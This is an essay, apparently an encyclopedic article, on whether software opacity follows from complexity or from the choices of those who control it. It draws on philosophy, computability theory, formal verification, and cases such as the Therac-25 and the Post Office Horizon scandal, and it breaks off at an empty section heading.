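# Is algorithmic inscrutability a necessary feature of complex software, or a product of power structures?

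## What it means for software to be opaque, and to whom

Software is opaque to a person who lacks the knowledge to understand or justify what it does. A familiar example is the bank clerk who can say only that the system decided to reject a credit card application. Complaints about opacity have become more common as banks, employers, courts and public offices have handed decisions about people to computer programs, especially those produced by machine learning, in which a computer derives the decision procedure from examples.

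Researchers disagree about where the opacity comes from. Some hold that part of it follows from the complexity of the software and would remain whoever controlled it (the necessity claim). Others hold that it results from the choices and position of those who build and deploy the system (the power claim). On that view, the controller, meaning the person or organisation that decides on a system's design, use and disclosure, either withholds the missing knowledge or could have produced it and never did. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who argued in 2018 that no system is wholly inscrutable, is the best-known defender of the power claim.

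The answer matters because the remedies differ. If opacity is necessary, a society can accept complex systems as they are or keep them out of certain decisions, and a law that demanded a full explanation of each decision would in effect ban them. If controllers choose opacity, a legislature can forbid it. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, drew the same contrast: people can reverse deliberate concealment, though powerful interests will resist, whereas opacity that lies in the mechanism goes away only when somebody redesigns the system without that mechanism. A bank that falsely blames mathematics for its secrecy escapes a duty it could meet, while a regulator who wrongly suspects concealment may obtain documents that help nobody.

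### A written loan rule and a trained model

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on small loans. It approves applicants who earn at least $30,000 a year, spend less than 40 per cent of that income on existing debts, and have missed no payments in the past two years, and it refuses everyone else. The credit department wrote down these three conditions before the programmer began. Its document is the specification, a statement of what the program must do that others can use to check it. If the programmer typed "at most 40 per cent" instead of "less than 40 per cent", the program would wrongly approve an otherwise qualified applicant at exactly 40 per cent, and a reader who has both the specification and the code could find the faulty line.

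That reader can work out the decision for any applicant, name the condition that a refused applicant failed, and tell him what would have to change. She can't learn why the limit is 40 per cent rather than 35, because the code doesn't include the reasons for its rules. She would have to ask the credit department.

Now suppose the bank drops the rule and trains a neural network on its past loans. The network takes in twenty facts about an applicant, x₁ to x₂₀, and feeds them to fifty small calculating units. Each unit multiplies every fact by a number of its own, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A last step multiplies the fifty results by fifty further numbers and adds everything up:

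score = b + Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, cⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

The bank lends to applicants whose score exceeds a cut-off. The letters w, v, c and b stand for the 1,101 weights, which nobody sets by hand. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the scores with past borrowers' outcomes and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. This produces a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules a person wrote.

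If the bank hands over the whole file, the reader can compute any applicant's score on paper with 1,050 multiplications, then change one fact and compute it again. She will not find a debt limit, because there isn't one. Suppose one unit calculates twice the applicant's debt minus his income, in thousands of dollars. For a man with an income of 40 and debts of 10, the result is negative, so the unit passes on zero, and another thousand of debt changes nothing. For a man with an income of 20 and debts of 15, the unit passes on 10, and another thousand of debt raises that to 12, so the same extra debt counts against him but not against the first man. One such unit is easy to read, but fifty are much harder, because each draws on twenty facts and they switch on and off for different people.

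The specification has changed as well. The bank can state a goal, such as lending to people who will repay, and measure how often the network misses it. But no document specifies what this applicant's score should be, so nobody can identify one of the 1,101 numbers as the error.

### Opaque to whom

Philosophers usually start from a definition that Paul Humphreys (2009) wrote for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. On this definition, a process is epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The relevant elements are, roughly, the steps that bear on whether the result is right, and Humphreys allowed that they vary with the kind of process. Even with a mathematical proof, two readers may disagree about which steps need stating.

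Whether software is opaque depends on the person and the time. The three-condition rule is transparent to the programmer and opaque to an applicant who has never seen it, until the bank shows it to him. The network is opaque to that applicant, to the loan officer who sees only a score, and to some degree to the engineer who trained it. Calling either system "opaque" without saying to whom leaves out the fact that separates the two claims.

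Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought most of computational science was essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. He dismissed the reply that people could in principle do without the computer. But in the same paper he wrote that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that computers now have to solve step by step, the opacity of the link between model and application would disappear. So even essential opacity depends partly on the available methods, and a critic can always ask whether a better method exists. According to Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, the philosopher Newman asked this about software in 2016 and suggested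 that suitable construction might avoid the opacity.

Beisbart also found a weakness in the definition itself. If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, scientists know the outcome of each, so it is not opaque. Nobody can know every step when the steps are single additions, but then it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek had tried to repair the definition in 2018 by calling a process opaque when a person cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. Beisbart takes this to mean that people cannot check the process's correctness by hand. The standard example is the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which involves more than a thousand configurations.

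The loan network shows why this repair falls short. At a minute for each multiplication, a clerk could check one score in a little over two working days, so the network is transparent by the test of checking by hand. The clerk would then know that the score was correct but still couldn't tell the applicant why he got it. The case better fits Beisbart's own proposal that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

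His proposal concerns human beings in general, whereas the power claim is about particular people. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, accounts for particular people by treating opacity as a relation between a person and a system. If the bank could find out why it refused a customer a card but doesn't tell them, he calls the opacity "shallow" and attributes it to a decision by the party in power. If the experts don't know either, he calls it "standard". His "deep" opacity, which nobody can remove, mostly concerns what a body of data might reveal about people once someone applies a future method to it or combines it with other data. Müller is slightly inconsistent about the experts and their network, the case that matters most here. He writes in one place that the limit applies to what experts can know even after research, and in another that an expert analyst can overcome it. The necessity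 claim depends on the first statement being true.

Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, paraphrases Humphreys's notion of opacity as the inability to follow a process in time to help the person who has to decide or answer for the result. He treats this as a trade-off between the value of the output and the time and resources needed to follow how it was produced. One of his examples is a mathematical proof that an AI system delivers without any record of how it got there, so a skilled mathematician still has to check it. He adds that this kind of opacity is not unique to AI, since human minds are opaque to one another and bureaucracies are opaque to the rulers who set them up. That is a good reason not to treat trained models as uniquely opaque, but it leaves open whether a given case of opacity was avoidable.

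### Burrell's three kinds

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* provides the most widely used classification of opacity, which separates three sources that earlier writers had treated as one.

One kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, companies conceal an algorithm because it is worth money, as with Google's search ranking method, or because people who knew the details would manipulate their data to get a better result. Governments give the second reason for concealing how they rank citizens by likelihood of tax fraud. This kind of opacity fits the claim that power structures produce inscrutability, and litigants challenged it in court both before and after Burrell wrote.

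Another kind of opacity comes from a lack of technical skill. An applicant who received the source code of the three-condition rule might not understand it, though any programmer could explain it to him in a minute. Teaching more people to code would help, as would journalists who specialise in the subject. Neither necessity nor power fully explains this kind of opacity. Programmers can understand the code, which counts against necessity, and the opacity can exist without anyone hiding anything. But a bank's position lets it hire a programmer more easily than most of its applicants can.

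The claim that inscrutability is necessary relies on Burrell's remaining kind of opacity. She traced it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason and find meaning. A dimension is one quantity that the model takes into account, and a large model may work with tens of thousands of them. Optimisation repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce error, and nothing in that procedure favours weights that correspond to concepts people already have.

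Burrell's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A small grey image, say twenty pixels by twenty, enters the network as 400 brightness values, and the units combine these much as the loan network combines its twenty facts. A person explaining why a scrawl is an 8 will mention two closed loops, one above the other. She pointed out that the units don't divide the work into features like loops or horizontal bars. A unit responds to a scatter of light and dark areas that has no name, so a reader who inspects it can see exactly which areas matter but can't put the pattern into words.

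She also examined a spam filter. It breaks an email into words, ignores their order, and adds up a weight for each word in its vocabulary. If the total passes a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder. Human readers recognise a type of story, such as the stranger with a frozen fortune who needs to use someone's bank account, but the filter doesn't represent the story and may give a large weight to a word as plain as "our" or "click".

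The digit network and the spam filter are opaque in different ways. The reader cannot say what the parts of the digit network stand for, whereas every part of the spam filter has a plain meaning. The weight on "click", for example, is the amount by which that word pushes a message towards the spam folder. Anyone can list the ten words that contributed most to a verdict, but they still would not know why those words should matter.

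### Too complex to follow, or too strange to accept

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, split the last of Burrell's three kinds of opacity along roughly this line. They call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot grasp them even when they can inspect the model. They call it *nonintuitive* when people can grasp the rules but cannot give a sensible account of why they should hold. They reserve the word "opacity" for a process that people know about but whose workings its owner conceals, while Burrell uses it for all three kinds.

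Their minimum test of understanding, which comes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can run the model in her head and get from the inputs to the right output. Four mathematical properties affect how hard this is. In a *linear* model, a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount. In a *monotonic* model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. In a *continuous* model, the output makes no sudden jumps. The fourth property is *dimensionality*, the number of variables, and people cannot picture more than three at once.

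The written loan rule has some of the features on this list, yet a child could apply it. It is neither linear nor continuous, because an applicant at 39.9 per cent gets the loan and one at 40.1 per cent does not. These features do little to obscure a rule with three conditions, but they make a system much harder to understand when it has many variables and the effect of each depends on the others, as in the network.

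A person who cannot run the model in her head may lose less than it seems, according to the computer scientist Ed Felten. In *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?*, a 2017 post for Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), he argued that what-if questions can always be answered. The bank can feed in the same applicant with an extra $1,000 of income and see what happens. Felten concluded that complexity blocks only the big picture, and never the question of which factors might have changed a particular person's result. A reader objected in a comment that in some systems a tiny change of input produces a large and unpredictable change of output, so one could not infer the result for an extra $501 from the results for $500 and $1,000. The objection has force, because even if each of the loan network's twenty facts could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ possible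 applicants, too many to ask about. Felten's point still holds for the one applicant who wants to know what would have got him the loan, but it is much weaker for a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats everybody.

Nonintuitive rules cause a different problem. Princeton CITP gives the example of a credit algorithm that considers the colour of an applicant's socks because unimpeachable evidence shows that sock colour predicts default. If the bank added this as a fourth condition to its written rule, the rule would still be easy to apply. The applicant would know exactly why he was refused, but he would be no more satisfied than before. Selbst and Barocas doubt that demanding causes instead of correlations would help, since the true causes of human behaviour can be as tangled and surprising as any pattern found through machine learning. They recommend looking beyond the model at what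 its developers tried and rejected, what constraints they worked under, and how much care they took. The controller either has records of this process or failed to keep them, so a complaint that seems to be about mathematics can turn out to be the controller's responsibility.

### What each side has to prove

Defenders of the necessity claim need a case in which secrecy and lack of skill play no part, and a competent reader with the open file and enough time still cannot say why the system does what it does. The loan network is a plausible candidate. But they must also show that the task required the complexity. If the bank could have kept its three conditions and lost no more money on bad loans, the opacity came from its decision to train a network, not from the task. Finally, they must show that the obstacle is more than a gap in present methods of the kind that Humphreys admitted new mathematics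 could close.

Defenders of the power claim must argue that no opacity that matters would remain if a controller disclosed everything and did all the testing and record-keeping it could. Showing that companies keep secrets, which nobody denies, does not establish this. The hardest case for them is the engineer who cannot explain her own network even though nothing is hidden from her. They can answer that she is seeking the wrong kind of understanding. She cannot run the network in her head, but understanding it could instead mean being able to justify its use. For that, a record of why the bank chose these data, what it tested and how often the network errs may be enough, even though nobody has traced the computation through its fifty units.

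The two claims exclude each other only in their strongest forms. The necessity claim is that *some* opacity follows from complexity, and one sound example would establish it. That example would refute a power claim that allowed no exceptions, but not the claim that most opacity is created by those who control the software. A bank may well have a neural network that its own engineers do not understand and also hide it from applicants. If a court ordered the bank to disclose the network, the applicants could examine it but would understand it no better than the engineers do.

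## 1950 to 1996: large programs that nobody fully understood

Since the 1960s, programmers have complained that they don't fully understand their software, mostly about programs whose every line a person had typed. Journalists who discovered machine learning in the 2010s often wrote as though the problem were new. An essay in the magazine Eurozine cites a 2016 headline in The Verge, which announced that deep learning was creating computer systems "we don't fully understand". If the older programs were opaque to their own makers, machine learning cannot be the only cause of inscrutability, and in several of them secrecy wasn't the main problem either.

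### Machines faster than their makers

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program that played checkers on IBM's computers.

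A simple game-playing program scores each possible move and plays the one with the highest score. The score is a sum of quantities, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Between games, the learning version reviewed the record and calculated which weights would have fitted the games won rather than those lost. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer. It was already a trained model, though a small one whose inputs all had plain meanings.

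Wiener allowed that people can perhaps understand, "sooner or later", the behaviour of any machine they build. He worried that understanding would come too late, because criticism is useless once the machine has finished. A driver may see the wall only when it is too late to brake. If a computer runs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

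This is a modest form of the necessity claim, and a fairly strong one. It depends on machines being faster than people, which disclosure doesn't change. But somebody decides how fast a machine may act and whether it must wait for approval, and the factory owner could have set a limit on his stock. Wiener's article also shows how much a person can learn from a program's design alone. Without tracing a single game, he could see that the checkers program was clumsy at the end of a game because it applied the same strategy at every stage, although an almost empty board calls for moving into position more than for direct attack.

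Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* a few months later. He insisted that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. That may well be true, but it doesn't refute Wiener's point, because a programmer can supply every rule and still fail to foresee what the rules will do together.

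In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967), the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky called it a superstition that people can program only what they have already formulated precisely. In further passages that Eurozine quotes, he granted that a computer demands exact spelling and punctuation, but denied that this means the programmer knows exactly what the program will do. He compared large programs to little societies of processes whose interactions nobody can fully picture in advance. He added that once several people worked on one program from separate terminals, "There isn't any one programmer," so it no longer made sense to say that the program did what its programmer told it to do.

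### Programs without a theory

By 1972 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that what Wiener had described as a possibility had become ordinary fact. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) distinguished two ways of making a complex program. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theory, so a user who disputed a result had either found a programming error or disagreed with a particular piece of mathematics, which he could look up. But programmers had made many of the programs that governments and armies relied on by combining techniques until the result worked. Weizenbaum had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games.

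Teams wrote these large programs over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anybody used them. In the chapter "Incomprehensible Programs" of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Eurozine quotes at length, Joseph Weizenbaum argued that no person or small group could then understand how the programs worked inside. Decisions then followed rules that nobody knew explicitly. The rules also became almost impossible to change, because altering a part without knowing what depends on it is likely to break the whole, and he concluded that such systems can only grow.

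Weizenbaum cared most about how this affected responsibility. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine its author and disagree with him. The Pentagon's systems, he argued, had no such author. Policy makers believed they were still making the decisions, but no human being was responsible any longer for "what the machine says".

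Weizenbaum described opacity that remains when nobody is hiding anything, and people often cite him to support the claim that inscrutability is necessary. But the causes he gave are mostly things an organisation can influence, such as staff who leave and code that grows without a plan. A complicated program can also rest on a theory, as Mathlab did. Weizenbaum himself refused to call the outcome inevitable. He wrote that people had to wake from the self-fulfilling dream that technology develops by itself and individuals are powerless to intervene. His evidence is also thin, since he offered no measurements and his most alarming examples were military systems that his readers could not examine.

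He had a stronger case when he said in 1987, according to Eurozine, that no single person can fully grasp any large system, because each system is the product of a history that is no longer available. His example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy in about ten thousand lines of code, a fifth of the length of an average iPhone app in 2013. But a group with good records may be able to understand a system that is too much for one person. The novelist Stanisław Lem had observed in 1964 that no one understands all the machinery of modern industry and that only society as a whole has this knowledge. People accept this limit with power stations and telephone networks without concluding that those systems are inscrutable.

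In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) treated incomprehensibility as dependent on who uses a system and for what, much as Humphreys later treated opacity. The thesis also extended the idea to a system's purpose. If an organisation reshapes a problem until a computer can handle it, users may fully understand the program and still misunderstand what problem it solves.

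### What no program can decide about all programs

Two mathematical results show that no program can inspect every other program and correctly report whether it behaves as it should. Writing such an inspector therefore cannot always solve Weizenbaum's difficulty, that the people who understood a program have gone. These results are the strongest evidence from before modern machine learning that inscrutability is a necessary feature of complex software.

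One is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program H could take any program p and any input x and always determine correctly whether p, running on x, eventually stops. Then a programmer could use H to write a second program, D. Given a program p, D uses H to check whether p stops when it receives its own text as input, and then does the opposite: if H returns yes, D runs for ever, and if H returns no, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's result is about D itself, so D runs for ever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

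Henry Gordon Rice extended this from stopping to behaviour in general in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). His theorem concerns properties of which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not how it is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

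The proof turns a P-checker into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a program C decides P. Assume that a program which runs for ever on every input lacks P (if it has P, the same argument works for "not P"), and pick some program Q that does have P. To find out whether a program p stops on input x, write a new program R that does the following with any input y:

1. Run p on x and throw away the result.
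2. Run Q on y and give its answer.

If p stops on x, R always reaches the second step and gives the same answers as Q, so R has P. If p never stops on x, R never gets past the first step, so it behaves like the program that runs for ever and therefore lacks P. C could then be used to determine in every case whether p stops on x, which no program can do.

The theorem means that a regulator can't have a tool that always determines correctly, for any program a bank sends her, whether it would ever lend to an applicant whose debts exceed the limit. But it rules out only a single method for all programs, and does not imply that any particular program is beyond understanding. The regulator can check the three-condition loan rule by reading it, and she can require banks to submit only programs of a kind that a tool can check. She could also use a tool that sometimes returns "don't know". The theorem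 therefore leaves room for programs designed to be checked, which Kroll would later rely on.

Both results also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program on it that takes no further input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Someone could in principle find out which by watching it run, but one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than two thousand digits, so watching is of little practical use. The loan network is exempt from Rice's theorem for a stronger reason, since it always finishes after the same short calculation. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the network is hard to understand, although other hardness results do apply to neural networks.

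### A kernel with a proof

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best-known example of what Rice's theorem allows. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reported a proof that seL4's code does only what its specification permits. The code was about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The proof was some 200,000 lines, and a proof assistant called Isabelle checked every step.

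The team had designed the kernel with the proof in mind, avoiding features of C that make programs hard to reason about, such as jumps from one place in the code to another. The proof took roughly twenty person-years, including developing tools, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. It exposed 144 defects in code that people had already been using. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the assembler code and the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) worked correctly, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler.

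So a controller can get a program with a firm guarantee if the program is small and he is willing to pay for the proof. Eurozine puts the Firefox browser at about ten million lines. Even if the effort of a proof rose only in proportion to length, proving Firefox would take more than twenty thousand person-years. That is a real obstacle, and it doesn't come from anyone hiding anything. But somebody chose to write ten million lines, and a controller can keep the safety-critical part small enough to prove.

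Thirty years earlier, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted that such proofs would persuade nobody. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used it in other work, not because somebody has written out every logical step. Mistakes tend to come to light along the way. A proof about a real program would be very long, very dull and useless outside that program, so nobody would read it and it would never go through the process that makes proofs trustworthy. They also objected that the specification of a real program can be as long and messy as the program, in which case the proof connects two things that nobody is sure about.

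They were right that people would not read the proofs, since hardly anyone will read 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Their conclusion about trust has held up less well. A small core program checks each step of every Isabelle proof, and many people use that core for unrelated work, so the social process now applies to the checker. Some evidence also suggests that unread proofs deserve trust. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed large numbers of random programs to compilers and found errors in every compiler they tested. One of these, CompCert, had been mostly proved correct. Using about six years of processor time, they found errors in its unproved parts but no wrong translations by the proved parts.

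The objection about specifications has held up better. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found sixteen bugs in three formally verified systems. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code around the verified parts. Rosenberg had warned in 1980 that technical remedies like verification mostly address the program and leave the larger system around it unchanged. The loan network has no specification of which scores are right, so nobody can prove its scores correct.

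### The Therac-25 and the four barriers

Proving a program correct takes a lot of work and most software is released without it, so somebody has to answer for the errors that remain. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), described four barriers to this accountability. When many people contribute to a system, no single person seems to be at fault ("many hands"). Programmers and users treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer and enquire no further. Finally, companies claim full ownership of their software while their licences disclaim liability for what it does. None of these barriers requires the software to be hard to understand, so her account is a version of the power claim that does not depend on secrecy.

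One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, went back and changed it to "e" for electrons, and finished the form within a few seconds. The software had already begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it did not detect changes made during that time. The machine then fired the strong beam with no target in its path. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which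 the operator's manual did not explain. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same flaw, but separate protective circuits stopped the beam. AECL had left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

AECL told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. After a second patient received one in April, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator repeated the entries until they could produce the message at will. They found that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained this.

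Nissenbaum's barriers fit the case unevenly. One person wrote the software, so the problem of many hands did not apply to the programming, but other people removed the circuits, judged the machine safe and put it into use. Treating bugs as inevitable was a serious problem, though in an unusual form. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the ground that testing had reduced them. The computer was hardly a scapegoat. After an earlier accident AECL blamed a switch, and staff at a hospital in Georgia trusted the machine over a patient who said that it had burned her. This confidence in the computer ended the enquiry as effectively as blaming it would have. Ownership without liability fits least well, because victims or their families sued, AECL settled, and the American regulator declared the machine defective.

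Once Hager had shown how to trigger the fault, programmers could find it in the code and explain it in a few sentences. The fault had stayed hidden because AECL had written little documentation, tested the software poorly and dismissed the reports of injury. This is good evidence for the version of the power claim in which the controller never produces an understanding it could have had. The case also counts against the idea that only large programs can be opaque to their makers, since the Therac-25's software was small and had a single author.

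Aircraft makers have taken a different approach to software that is too complex to understand completely in a reasonable time. According to Eurozine, they install two, three or even four versions of safety-critical electronics, with software from separate teams, and compare the results. If there are three versions, two that agree can overrule the third. The controller can build in this protection without completely understanding any version. AECL gave up similar protection when it removed the Therac-20's independent circuits.

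### Whether outsiders do better with a trained model

Lo (2022) claims in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* that the people who make large conventional programs have a greater advantage over outsiders than the people who train models, which reverses the usual comparison between old software and machine learning. Programmers know the logic of what they wrote, even if they can't foresee every interaction, whereas an outsider faces a mass of code that only an expert in that area can criticise. The weights of a neural network mean as little to the data scientists who trained it as to anyone else, though the data scientists still know better how they collected the data, which type of model they chose and which features they gave it.

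Lo also argues that a small team of auditors could inspect how a model is trained, because the training code is often short, relying on standard libraries, and usually runs on separate machines from the finished product. A large conventional program would need far more readers than an audit can supply. Companies would also find it harder to claim trade secrecy, because the complexity is no longer in their own code. Publishing a conventional program's code may not be enough, because it doesn't guarantee readers. Lo cites a study by Ozment and Schechter of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, in which weaknesses in the original code survived for a median of at least 2.6 years even though anyone could read it.

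But Lo has not compared actual audits of the two kinds of software, and the cases above only partly support his claim. Hager criticised the Therac-25's code more effectively than its makers had, without ever seeing it, and his discovery led to particular lines that AECL could correct. An outsider can test the loan network in the same way and find that it treats some group badly, but neither she nor the bank can then identify the faulty weight. Their knowledge is more equal, as Lo says, but only because the bank knows less, which does not help the applicant.

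The data may be no easier to audit than code. The bank trained its network on past loans, so the file contains only people it had agreed to lend to. Unlike the bank's staff, an auditor who has only the file does not know whom the bank used to turn away or why. Lo himself says insiders' remaining advantage lies in the choice of data, which is where much of the unfairness in such a model is likely to start. He also concedes in a footnote that automated tools might one day let outsiders audit large bodies of code, which would remove much of the contrast.

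His claim is most convincing for an auditor with a small staff, full access to the training process and an interest in how the controller made the system. Lo doubts that many private companies would grant that access without incentives or regulation, and he wants governments to require third-party audits. Until they do, the bank can refuse the auditor access whether or not it understands its own network.

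## 1999 to 2019: systems hidden by their owners, and what disclosure revealed

The law usually allows a bank to turn an auditor away. *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale, is the best-known account of how companies use this advantage. Pasquale argued that banks, credit raters and internet companies collect ever more information about people while disclosing as little as they can about what they do with it, an arrangement he compared to a one-way mirror.

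He described three ways companies keep a system closed. They put up barriers such as locks and passwords, which he called "real" secrecy, and they rely on legal duties that forbid insiders to talk. If somebody gets a right to look anyway, the company can obfuscate, for example by answering a request for information with 30 million pages.

Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, claimed that markets follow an "unredeemably opaque" invisible hand and that no regulator can get more than a glimpse of how they work. If so, there is little point in regulating them. Pasquale asked whether financiers keep their dealings opaque to shut regulators out. Secrecy and disclosure laws largely determine what outsiders can find out about a company, and legislatures can change those laws, as several have done since 2018.

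Pasquale defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". That definition makes all opacity curable, so it doesn't help settle whether some systems are beyond understanding. But he accepted that the formulas of banks and internet companies would be hard to follow even if the companies published them, and that financiers had answered disclosure rules by inventing more complicated transactions. He wanted regulators to limit complexity in such cases, and suggested that a transaction too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to allow. He thought secrecy mattered more than complexity in search engines and social networks, which is difficult to check because an outsider can't tell how comprehensible a secret method would be.

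One reviewer, David Auerbach, objected that even insiders at such companies can't control the effects of their algorithms. Pasquale replied in a 2016 post for the London School of Economics that people should distrust this "sweet mystery of machine learning" when companies use it to argue against regulation. He quoted the head of the lending company Affirm, who answered "I wouldn't know" when asked why it had made a certain loan. Even if nobody can follow the calculation, he argued, a regulator can find out what data went into it, forbid the use of health records in credit scores, refuse privileges to a bank that can't explain its decisions to customers, and test whether the results disadvantage particular groups.

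These rules are sensible, but they don't support the power claim, because they would let a society govern even a system that nobody understands. Affirm's head seems to have known no more than his customers. Supporting the power claim requires cases in which someone forced the disclosure of a system and competent people could then understand it.

### Trade secrets in criminal trials

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (Moore, 2017) pointed out that copyright law permits fair use and patent law makes inventors describe their inventions in detail, but trade secret law has no adequate limits of this sort. Trade secret law makes it hard to judge whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing it, a difficulty that Buccafusco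 and colleagues (2025) call *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*.

Secrecy is most serious when the software helps to send someone to prison. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) describes how developers of software for policing, evidence and parole refuse to tell defendants how it works. According to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, which draws on her research, courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have denied defence lawyers the source code of forensic programs on trade secret grounds.

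Wexler argued that a trade secret privilege in criminal cases is harmful, unnecessary and without historical basis. A judge can instead issue a protective order, which lets the defence's experts examine the code but forbids them to share it. Developers answer that nobody needs the code, because validation studies have already tested the program on samples of known composition. This is a serious argument, since testing can reveal errors that someone reading the code would miss.

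A New York case shows its weakness. The city's medical examiner had developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, which estimated how much more probable a DNA mixture was if a suspect had contributed to it than if he had not. The office withheld the code until 2016, when a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to disclose it. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, read the code and found a function that left some of the genetic data out of the calculation, which users would not necessarily have noticed. The office maintained that its method was sound. Whether or not the omission changed any verdict, defendants had no way to raise it while the code was secret.

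### Horizon's error log

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran for it. If Horizon showed that cash was missing, the subpostmaster who ran the branch had to make up the difference. The authorities wrongly prosecuted around 1,000 people, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026). Some went to prison, and some took their own lives.

One of the faults arose when a branch recorded a delivery of cash. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland entered £8,000. The screen didn't move on, so she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. After four entries Horizon's total was £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 similar incidents going back to 2010. Once traced, this fault is as easy to explain as the one in the Therac-25.

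Fujitsu's support staff recorded such problems in the Known Error Log, which subpostmasters never saw. In autumn 2010, staff of Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a different fault, which had affected about sixty branches. They noted that wider knowledge of it could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases about its figures. That October, the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, without telling her lawyers about the fault. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

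When 555 subpostmasters later sued, the Post Office resisted disclosing the log, arguing that it was irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu. After the claimants obtained it, their computer expert could match recorded faults to losses in particular branches. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

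Horizon is strong evidence for the claim that inscrutability is a product of power structures. Fujitsu's engineers knew about many of the faults, the Post Office knew about some and could have asked about the rest, and the subpostmasters knew only that their accounts didn't balance. Horizon was a large system, and perhaps no single engineer understood all of it, but a subpostmaster accused of theft needed only the log entries that matched her losses.

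### The presumption that computers work

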